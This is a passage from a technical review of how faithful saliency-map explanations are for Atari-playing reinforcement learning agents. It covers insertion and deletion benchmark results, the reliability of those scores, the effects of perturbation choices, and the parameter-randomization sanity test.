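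| | Breakout | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | **0.85** | −0.7 | −0.54 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| | Frostbite | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | **0.4** |
| | Space Invaders | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 | **0.89** |
| Q-value, random | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | **1.1** | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| | Breakout | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.98 | **−0.48** | −0.53 | −2.21 |
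| | Frostbite | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | **0.92** | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| | Space Invaders | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 | **−0.39** | −1.12 | −0.81 | −0.88 | −1.1 |

The black curves are as expected from the formulas. SARFA, which compares the chosen action with the others, scores best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. In Pac-Man it scores 1.7, while the random map scores 0.06. On Q-values, it scores far below Occlusion Sensitivity in Pac-Man and Frostbite. This was the first computational test of SARFA's faithfulness on Atari. Puri and colleagues had run their automated evaluation only on chess and used Atari for illustrative examples.

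Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses a single Q-value, has the highest Q-value scores in Pac-Man and Frostbite, while LIME has the highest in Breakout and Space Invaders. Occlusion Sensitivity also scores well on the advantage, coming second to SARFA in both Pac-Man and Frostbite. A pixel that raises the chosen action's Q-value more than those of the other actions will rank high under either method's formula.

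The seven methods beat the random map in 54 of 56 comparisons on the black curves, but in only 21 of 56 on the random curves. On the random curves, no method beats the random map on the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders, and only RISE beats it on Q-values in Pac-Man and Frostbite. The random curves alone would give a user little reason to trust any of these maps, except perhaps those from RISE.

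Breakout is the exception to most of these patterns. One of the LIME variants leads on three of the four measures, and LIME with SLIC comes first or second on all of them. But the scores in Breakout vary the most between states. For example, the standard deviation of the leading Q-value score is 9.6, which is larger than the score.

### Matching the perturbation to the test

The weak results on the random curves come partly from the search's choice of black patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and black circles for SARFA. Huber and colleagues suspected this, so they repeated the benchmark with gray patches and blurred circles and left the other settings unchanged. The next table compares the versions on the measure that suits each method, Q-values for Occlusion Sensitivity and advantages for SARFA.

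| Method and game | Black version: black curve | Black version: random curve | Gray or blurred version: black curve | Gray or blurred version: random curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Occlusion, Breakout | 3.16 | −0.72 | 1.99 | −0.83 |
| Occlusion, Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 3.54 |
| Occlusion, Space Invaders | 1.01 | −0.7 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| SARFA, Pac-Man | 1.7 | −0.74 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
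| SARFA, Breakout | 0.53 | −0.92 | 0.21 | −0.4 |
| SARFA, Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| SARFA, Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.02 |

In Pac-Man, changing the color of the patch almost exactly swaps the two results of Occlusion Sensitivity. The gray version would have been the best method by far on the random curve, but on the black curve it scores lower than the random map (0.32 against 0.53). Gray Occlusion Sensitivity falls below the random map on the black Q-value curve in all four games. Both versions use the same agent, states and formula, so this difference is not evidence of which method is better in general.

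A likely reason is that the two patch colors affect the background differently. A black patch over a dark corridor in Pac-Man barely changes the frame, so the corridor gets almost no saliency. Ranking the corridor low works for a curve that starts from black, but not for one that starts from noise, where restoring the background matters too. A gray patch brightens the corridor, so the background gets saliency too. The gray patch may also resemble the noise in the test, which has the average brightness of a medium gray.

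In these tests, blurring did not make a method less dependent on a choice of color, although it was meant to. SARFA with blur does well on the random curves but loses most of its lead on the black ones, much like Occlusion Sensitivity with gray.

The additional runs also help separate the effect of the formula from that of the perturbation. SARFA with blur uses blurred circles of radius 2, and Noise Sensitivity uses blurred circles of radius 3. SARFA has the higher advantage score in all four games on both types of curve, for example 1.12 against −0.03 on the random curve in Pac-Man, but its Q-value scores are not consistently higher. This pattern supports the claim that SARFA's formula captures the choice of action better, although the difference in radius may contribute to the higher advantage scores.

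Huber and colleagues conclude that no method identifies the most relevant region for a decision in general. Each combination of formula and perturbation answers a narrower question:

- SARFA with black circles shows which visible objects mattered to the choice of action, at least where the background is black, as in Pac-Man.
- Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches shows which visible objects mattered to the agent's estimate of how good the state is.
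- The gray and blurred versions ask where a disturbance of the picture would change these outputs. The disturbed region may be empty background, so a high score there does not mean that an object was present.

RISE comes closest to a compromise, but in Pac-Man it scores only 0.21 on the black advantage curve, where SARFA scores 1.7. Huber and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then searching for settings that fit it. This is sensible for someone who wants to know, say, which ghost made Pac-Man turn. But the user then has to choose the perturbation on grounds other than the insertion score, because either choice will score well on a test that matches it.

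### How certain are the differences?

The benchmark reports a standard deviation for each score, and dividing it by √1000 gives a rough standard error of the mean. In Pac-Man, SARFA has a black advantage score of 1.7 (standard deviation 0.8, standard error about 0.03), and Occlusion Sensitivity has a score of 1.23 (standard deviation 1.6, standard error about 0.05). If the two scores were independent, their difference of 0.47 would have a standard error of about 0.06 and would be far too large to be due to chance.

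This calculation assumes 1,000 independent states, but the states come from a continuous stream of play. Two neighboring frames show nearly the same positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, so the second one adds little information. If the scores of neighboring states have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the effective number of states is approximately

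$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The benchmark does not report $\rho$. If it were 0.9, the 1,000 states would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and every standard error would be 4.4 times as large. SARFA's lead over Occlusion Sensitivity in Pac-Man would then be only about twice its standard error. Its leads on the same measure in Frostbite and Space Invaders would still be more than three times their standard errors.

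Several other rankings are uncertain even without this correction. In Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity leads the best LIME variant by 0.25 on the black Q-value curve, with a standard error of about 0.2. In Space Invaders, the random map beats two LIME variants by 0.02 on the random advantage curve. The standard error is again about 0.2, so this difference doesn't show that either variant is better or worse than chance.

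These estimates are also rough in the other direction. All methods were scored on the same states, so a state-by-state comparison could detect smaller differences than one based on the separate standard deviations. None of this accounts for variation between separately trained agents.

### Later benchmarks for reinforcement learning

No independent replication of these scores appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest later work on Atari is *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compared five methods on DQN agents for Breakout and Pong. Two of them, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity (which *XRL-Bench* calls Perturbation Saliency), were also in the earlier benchmark. The other three use the network's internals. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the frame. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values, which measure the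 average effect on the output of adding a feature to each possible subset of the other features.

Xiong and colleagues measured fidelity in four ways, each averaged over different numbers of pixels:

- AIM is the share of states in which the agent still chooses the same action after the most important pixels are set to zero. Lower is better.
- AUM is the same share when the least important pixels are set to zero. Higher is better.
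- PGI is the average change in the output when a little random noise is added to the most important pixels. Higher is better.
- PGU is the same change for the least important pixels. Lower is better.

AIM is essentially a deletion curve that records whether the agent's action stays the same. AUM resembles an insertion curve read backward, because it removes the least important pixels first and leaves the most important ones visible.

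| Method | Breakout: AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | Pong: AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 1.748 | 0.347 | 0.111 | 0.160 | 2.271 | 0.699 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 1.755 | 0.384 | 0.114 | 0.153 | 2.453 | 1.164 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 1.812 | 0.364 | 0.128 | 0.169 | 2.213 | 0.770 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 1.225 | 0.991 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 2.375 | 1.500 |
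| Noise Sensitivity | 0.258 | 0.387 | 1.370 | 0.621 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 2.346 | 1.077 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful than perturbation-based ones. The best evidence is the AUM results in Breakout, where the three gradient-based methods preserve the action in about 65% of cases and SARFA in only 27%. The Pong results are much less clear. Both perturbation methods beat DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients on PGI, and all AUM scores lie between 0.148 and 0.169. Pong has six actions, so picking one at random would match the original action about 17% of the time.

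The comparison also puts the perturbation methods at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues used default settings throughout, and Noise Sensitivity blurs the frame while AIM and AUM set pixels to zero. A similar mismatch lowered the scores in the earlier benchmark. They also ranked the pixels by both the saliency score and its absolute value, and kept the better result. This could help only the gradient-based methods, because the perturbation methods produced only positive scores, for which the two rankings are identical. The table includes no random baseline.

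Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tried to predict a DQN's action from its saliency maps. They computed a map for every action and counted each part of the frame as a vote for the action whose map scored it highest. One version counted only the parts within the agent's reach, and another gave nearer parts more weight. They measured agreement, the share of states in which the vote matched the network's choice. In their experiments on Atari games, perturbation-based methods did significantly better than the alternatives.

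The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because agreement measures whether someone can work out the action from the maps, not whether the marked pixels are sufficient for the network. Agreement also depends on a rule for reach that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand for each game, such as the number of bricks between a given brick and the paddle in Breakout. A good prediction may be due as much to the rule as to the map.

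Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate their method differently. They train a network to estimate Shapley values and compare its estimates with exact ones. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Exact values require every subset of the features, so the computation doubles with each additional feature, and they could not check the accuracy even for larger Mastermind games with 24 to 36 features. An Atari frame has far too many features for this check. Their definition does avoid black or noisy frames, because it fills in missing features by averaging over states that the agent visits.

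Recent papers report similar curves for policies outside Atari. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robots that act on images and language, and it reruns the whole task rather than scoring single frames. It measures how often the robot succeeds with the top-ranked parts of the input removed, or with only those parts available. On deletion, its own method scores 0.810 and a simple method that leaves out one part at a time scores 0.780, which is no clear difference. On insertion, they score 0.104 and 0.017. All insertion scores are so low that the paper uses them only to rank the methods. For a neural network that plans vehicle routes, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) finds that three gradient-based methods are almost equally faithful by a perturbation test but highlight different types of features. Choosing the method with the highest score would therefore not settle which explanation to believe.

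Some AUCs reported for saliency maps don't measure faithfulness. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.908 for its method, but this is the area under a different curve. It measures how well the map separates task-relevant pixels from the rest, not whether the policy depends on them.

There is little quantitative evidence beyond the 2022 benchmark. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the area lacks systematic, quantitative analyses. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, report that surveys repeatedly list objective evaluation among the field's open needs. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that gradients can flow through, so that researchers can check explanations against a fully known mechanism. But so far that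 mechanism is the console itself, and they have not used it to score saliency maps of trained agents.

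## How reliable are insertion and deletion scores?

Insertion and deletion scores are not very reliable. On image classifiers, the ranking of saliency methods varies between images, and it can reverse when the experimenter deletes the least important pixels first instead of the most important. Some of the Atari scores also use Q-values that no real game state could have.

### Three kinds of agreement

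*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) is the main study of this problem. Nobody knows a network's true saliency map, so they could not check directly whether a score measures faithfulness. Instead, they checked whether scores are consistent, a weaker check borrowed from psychological testing, where researchers often can't observe the trait they want to measure either. A test that gives inconsistent results cannot be a good measure of anything, though a consistent one may still measure the wrong thing.

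They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four saliency methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which never looks at the network. Each map received three scores:

- The first was the average fall in the class probability as up to 100 pixels were replaced, most relevant first. Higher is better.
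- The second was the same fall with the least relevant pixels first. Lower is better.
- The third was the correlation between a pixel's saliency and the change in the output when only that pixel is replaced. Higher is better.

The replacement was either the dataset's average color or random colors. Tomsett and colleagues then asked whether the methods rank in the same order on different images (inter-rater reliability), whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images (inter-method reliability), and whether different scores agree when applied to the same maps (internal consistency).

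### Images disagree about which method is best

They measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the methods rank identically on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. The squared differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so $D_o$ is their mean, 2/3. Two ranks drawn at random from the six have an average squared difference of 1.6, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58. With complete rankings on many images, alpha nearly equals the average Spearman correlation over pairs of images.

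Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable. All of the values that Tomsett and colleagues found were lower. The table gives a selection.

| Score | Average color, with edge detector | Average color, without | Random colors, with edge detector | Random colors, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
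| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which ranks near the bottom on most images. Without it, alpha is 0.37. Alpha rises with the number of deleted pixels, and the deletions stopped at a tenth of the image, so longer curves might be more reliable.

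For the Atari benchmark, the rows for the least relevant pixels matter more, because removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same frames as inserting the most relevant ones first, in reverse order. This removal test is the closest the study comes to an insertion curve. It reaches an alpha of only 0.28, although it covers just the last tenth of such a curve.

A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which map is best for the next image. The average scores can still be precise, and with 10,000 images their confidence intervals were very narrow. A low alpha also does not prove that the score is at fault. If two methods are about equally faithful, or one is better for frogs and the other for trucks, their ranking would change from image to image even with a perfect score. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the network, the methods and the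 scores are very hard to separate. They present their results as an example of what can go wrong with one network and one task, and advise others to repeat the checks on their own data.

Huber and colleagues report no alpha for Atari, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough guess at how often one method beats another. SARFA has the highest average on the black advantage curve in Pac-Man. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, SARFA would beat Occlusion Sensitivity in only about 60% of states and the random map in about 97%.

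### Different scores disagree about the same maps

The average correlation between the scores of different saliency methods was 0.47 to 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were removed first (excluding the edge detector), but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel score. A high correlation is not necessarily desirable, because it may mean that the score depends more on the image than on the map. For example, the classifier may lose confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed.

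The third check supports this suspicion. A good map should score high when the most relevant pixels are removed first and low when the least relevant are removed first, so the two scores should be negatively correlated across images. But the correlations were positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. When DeepSHAP looked good on an image by one score, it tended to look bad by the other.

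The average rankings also conflicted. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the average color as the replacement, and DeepSHAP did best with random colors. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, and replacing these removes little that the classifier needs. An edge detector can therefore rank first even though its map contains no information about the network.

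The Atari benchmark's only baseline is a random map. A map that ranked pixels by brightness would restore the visible objects before the black background. It would probably beat the random map on the curves that replace removed pixels with black, even though it uses no information about the agent. Adding this baseline would show how much of a method's lead over the random map comes from separating objects from background.

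### Outputs for frames the agent never met

Both kinds of curve depend on the network's output for off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it was trained on. Training constrains the output only for frames that resemble the game. If the output falls when the ball is removed, the cause may be the lost information about the ball or the unfamiliar image. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* shows that even supposedly neutral replacement images affect both saliency maps and their evaluation.

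The Atari scores show signs of this. The rescaled Q-value curves all end at 1, and a curve that rose steadily from 0 to 1 would have an area below 1. But the average area under the black curves is 5.65 for Occlusion Sensitivity in Frostbite and 7.48 for LIME with Felzenszwalb segmentation in Breakout.

The area under a curve equals the curve's average height only if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. It appears to, because the random maps have areas between 0.51 and 0.56 in the other three games. If the axis counted the 84 rounds, the last round alone would normally add almost 1 to the area.

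If the original Q-values are positive, the Frostbite agent therefore gave partly restored frames, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the real frame. A few extreme states cannot explain this, because the mean area is 5.65 and the standard deviation is 3.1. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then implies that at least 69% of the states have an area above 1.

Areas above 1 don't prove a malfunction. As in the earlier ghost example, a map that restores the threats last creates frames that look better than the real one. Random maps can't do this systematically, but they still average 2.13 in Breakout, which may also be partly reasonable. A black screen contains no information about the state, so a good guess at its value would be the average over all states, which is too high for poor states. Dividing by a small original Q-value then magnifies the difference.

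Negative Q-values are harder to justify. The reward was the change in the game's score, which never falls in these four games, so the future reward cannot be negative. But in Space Invaders, the Q-value curve that starts from noise has a negative average for all seven methods and the random map, ranging from −0.39 to −1.12. The perturbed frames cause these negative values, so the curve at least partly measures how quickly restoring pixels produces frames the network can handle. This may be the only reason RISE has the best score here.

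### How replacement changed the results for breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the choice of replacement can matter. Their network, a transformer, classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They deleted parts of the scans in four ways. Two replaced the parts with "black" or "white", extreme values outside the range of the test images. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself, and the fourth, attention masking, left the deleted parts out of the transformer's computation.

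The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random maps and three of the methods. Lower is better.

| Replacement | Random map | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

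When the replacement is black, the best method beats the random map by only 0.009, and a researcher might conclude that none of the maps is worth using. With attention masking, the lead is 0.176. The replacement mainly changes how far the methods are from chance. The same two methods lead every time, and their confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't support the broader conclusion of Poolpol and colleagues that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The test set was also small (116 scans), and the network was right only 57% of the time.

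The network used on the scans had never received black as an input value, whereas black is the usual background in Atari games. Random noise is the Atari benchmark's closer equivalent to black in the scans, and with noise the benchmark's saliency methods barely differ from the random map. Attention masking can't be used on a DQN because it has no attention layers.

When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes (using absolute gradients), the deletion area under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. They suggest that part of the lead class-specific methods have over methods that cover every class comes from information about the class rather than from a better mechanism. The same may be true of SARFA's lead over Noise Sensitivity on the advantage, since only SARFA's formula is specific to the chosen action.

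### Repairs, and what they would cost for an agent

One proposed fix is to retrain the network on the altered images, so that they no longer differ from its training data. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the experimenter computes a map for every training image, replaces the pixels ranked most relevant and trains a new network from the same starting weights. If the maps identify the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. As Tomsett and colleagues point out, ROAR requires a great deal of computation and can score only a method as a whole, not a single map. The result also may not apply to the original network, since the new one may learn to use clues that the original did not use.

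ROAR takes much more computation for an agent because an agent has no fixed set of training images. The new agent would have to learn by playing a game in which every frame is masked, and each mask requires a saliency map of the original agent. At three seconds per map, the time limit in the Atari benchmark, computing the maps for ten million steps would take 347 days on one graphics card, for one method and one fraction of removed pixels. The new agent would also reach states that the original never visited, where the original's maps may be meaningless. It might also play badly just because its training run went badly.

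A version that needs less compute would save frames from the original agent's play, mask them and train a new network to predict that agent's actions. Computing the maps for 100,000 frames would take about three and a half days. But this would only test whether the remaining pixels are enough to predict the action, not whether an agent could learn the game from them.

Another weakness of both versions is that covering an object can still reveal where it is. A gray patch over the ball moves with it, so the new network can learn to follow the patch. The ball would then seem unimportant even if the original agent depended on it.

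ROAD (Remove and Debias), proposed by Yao Rong and colleagues in 2022, avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the removed region harder to recognize. This takes little extra computation for an Atari agent. ROAD would help more where the background isn't black, since replacing pixels with black already removes a ball from a black background almost without a trace, as ROAD would. But ROAD still creates impossible states, such as a Pac-Man maze without Pac-Man.

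In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) tried to make the scores more reliable by changing how the network is trained. They trained image classifiers on masked images, on images with small adversarial changes, or on both, and also tested focal loss, a training objective meant to make a classifier's confidence more accurate. They then compared Krippendorff's alpha for 12 saliency methods and eight scores. They report that these changes can raise alpha significantly and reduce the number of images a benchmark needs, but that the gain depends on the score, the dataset and the methods.

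Masking some frames while an agent learns would take fairly little extra computation, but it would produce a different agent, whose maps would not explain the original. If the masks often hid the ball, for instance, the agent might learn to rely more on the earlier frames.

Saliency maps can also be tested without removing any part of the image. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, combine four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and check whether the saliency falls on those two. They apply two of the three reliability checks to the resulting scores, those for agreement between images and between methods. The method has no obvious equivalent for Atari, because no quarter of a game screen belongs to one action in the way that each photograph belongs to one class.

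### One map for ten metrics

Since single scores are unreliable, it seems sensible to use several and trust a map that does well on all of them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) considers ten metrics, including insertion and deletion, and defines an ideal map. For any collection of pixel sets, the total saliency of each set in this map correlates as strongly as possible with the change in the output when that set is removed. The paper proves that such a map, if it exists, is optimal on all ten metrics.

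The proof for deletion compares two sets of pixels, A and B. If A has more total saliency, removing it must change the output at least as much as removing B, because otherwise another map would correlate better on these two sets. The k most salient pixels have the highest total saliency of any k pixels, so removing them has the largest possible effect. The deletion curve is therefore as low as possible at every step. For insertion, the same argument applies to the pixels that are still missing.

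The weak point is the assumption that the ideal map exists. For it to exist, the change in the output must never decrease as the total saliency removed increases, and this fails when pixels interact. In the earlier example, either of two fruits is enough to raise the Q-value by 4. If we add a pellet that raises it by 1, removing the pellet lowers the Q-value by 1 while removing one fruit changes nothing, so the pellet needs more saliency than either fruit. But removing both fruits lowers the Q-value by 4, while removing one fruit and the pellet lowers it by only 1, so each fruit also needs more saliency than the pellet, which is impossible.

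In this example, insertion and deletion also favor different maps. If the blank screen has a Q-value of 0, the areas are:

| Order of the pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, pellet, fruit | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Fruit, fruit, pellet | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Pellet, fruit, fruit | 2.83 | 3.50 |

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an Atari agent has a map that is optimal on all ten metrics. In practice, Guo and colleagues train a second network to approximate the ideal map. This network had the best or joint best average rank over the ten metrics on each of 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Its average rank was between 1.8 and 4.4, while a map that was optimal on every metric would have an average rank of 1.

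These results still show that one map can be optimized for many such metrics at once. The second network learned from existing maps that had passed a filter based on the same ten metrics, and its training also rewarded the correlation in the theorem. Its good scores are therefore not ten independent confirmations. All ten metrics are also computed by replacing parts of the input and recording the output, so if the network being explained responds oddly to incomplete frames, that can affect every score.

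## How does the parameter-randomization test work, and which methods pass it?

Of the five perturbation-based methods in the Atari benchmark, Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE pass the parameter-randomization test. LIME passes on two of the three similarity measures, and its result on the third is probably an artifact. Noise Sensitivity does worse, because its maps change little when random numbers replace the output layer's weights.

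The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, computes the saliency map again and measures how similar the new map is to the original. The scoring therefore does not need the half-restored frames that were a main weakness of insertion and deletion curves, but perturbation-based methods still alter frames to produce their maps.

### Why a faithful map should change

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network's weights contain what it learned in training. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, the map can't show what the trained network learned or help anyone find faults in it.

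For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so randomizing the weights changes the saliency map. An edge detector highlights sharp transitions in an image without using the network, so randomizing the weights cannot change its output. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps of the same photographs.

The test can only rule methods out. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but a wrong map can depend on them too. Huber and colleagues therefore tuned their methods for insertion curves rather than for this test. In their view, the test identifies methods that do not work at all but does not measure how well the others work.

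The parameter-randomization test has two versions. Cascading randomization replaces the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output layer to the input, until no learned weights are left. Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions and got similar results. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same findings with a uniform distribution.

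### Guided backpropagation fails on image classifiers

They randomized Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient passed because its maps changed as the weights did. So did Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

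Guided backpropagation is a small modification of the gradient. To compute a gradient, a program passes a signal $R$ backward from the output to the pixels. At a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, the ordinary signal continues only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also deletes negative signals:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

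Here $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps look cleaner than plain gradients, and researchers had used them widely.

Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps of a child's bone X-ray for a network trained to estimate age and for a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

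They trace the edges in such maps to the convolutional structure, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ followed by ReLUs, whose outputs it adds up. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $F$ at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform color, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline of an object can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave in a similar way.

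Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. A bird in one photograph remained recognizable in their maps after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the weights are. The random gradient determines the signs, while the image still determines much of the visible shape, so a viewer who sees only the shape would conclude that the map had hardly changed.

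Whether a method passes also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On EfficientDet-D0 it was as sensitive to the weights as the other methods, because that network has no ReLUs and guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN it got the lowest sensitivity score. The scores are rough because they come from visual judgments of 15 randomly sampled detections, but the explanation for EfficientDet-D0 follows from the formula for guided backpropagation. According to *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), the order in which layers are randomized and the preprocessing of the maps are also known problems with the test.

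### Shuffled labels and agents without labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, which randomizes the training data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. The network could only memorize the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the method cannot explain the relationship between images and labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still marked parts of the digits in the images that would look plausible to a person.

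This test is easy to apply to other tasks with labels. For example, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an object detector on random class labels and added noise to the coordinates of the boxes around the objects.

An Atari agent has no labels to shuffle. It learns from rewards, and its actions affect which frames and rewards it gets. A classifier can memorize shuffled labels because it sees the same wrongly labeled images again and again, but an agent keeps reaching new states, so shuffled rewards would not give it a false rule to memorize. If the rewards have nothing to do with its actions, the best estimate is roughly the same Q-value for every action. The agent would therefore learn very little, and comparing its maps with the original agent's would nearly repeat the parameter-randomization test.

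A researcher could instead save frames from a trained agent's play, shuffle the actions it chose and train a second network to memorize the shuffled pairings. But that network would classify frames rather than estimate future rewards.

### The procedure on Atari agents

The Atari benchmark uses cascading randomization, which starts with the output layer and randomizes one more layer at each step until no trained layer is left. In their preprint, Huber and colleagues list the five layers in the order FC2, FC1, Conv3, Conv2, Conv1. FC2 is the output layer, which computes the Q-values, FC1 is the hidden layer before it, and the three convolutional layers detect patterns in the frames.

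Only the first step isolates a single layer. If a map changes at the third step, the cause may be Conv3 alone or Conv3 combined with the two layers that were already random. Independent randomization would separate these possibilities, but the benchmark does not include it.

After each step, Huber and colleagues computed a new map of the same state and compared it with the trained network's map. With 1,000 states, this gave 6,000 maps per method and game, including the originals. They measured similarity in three ways, all taken from the work on classifiers.

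The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. It replaces each saliency value with its rank. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps and $n$ is the number of pixels, here 7,056. It is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps, in this case 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. For a pair of windows $x$ and $y$, it is

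$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ and two small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The index is high if the windows have similar average saliency, similar contrast and the same pattern.

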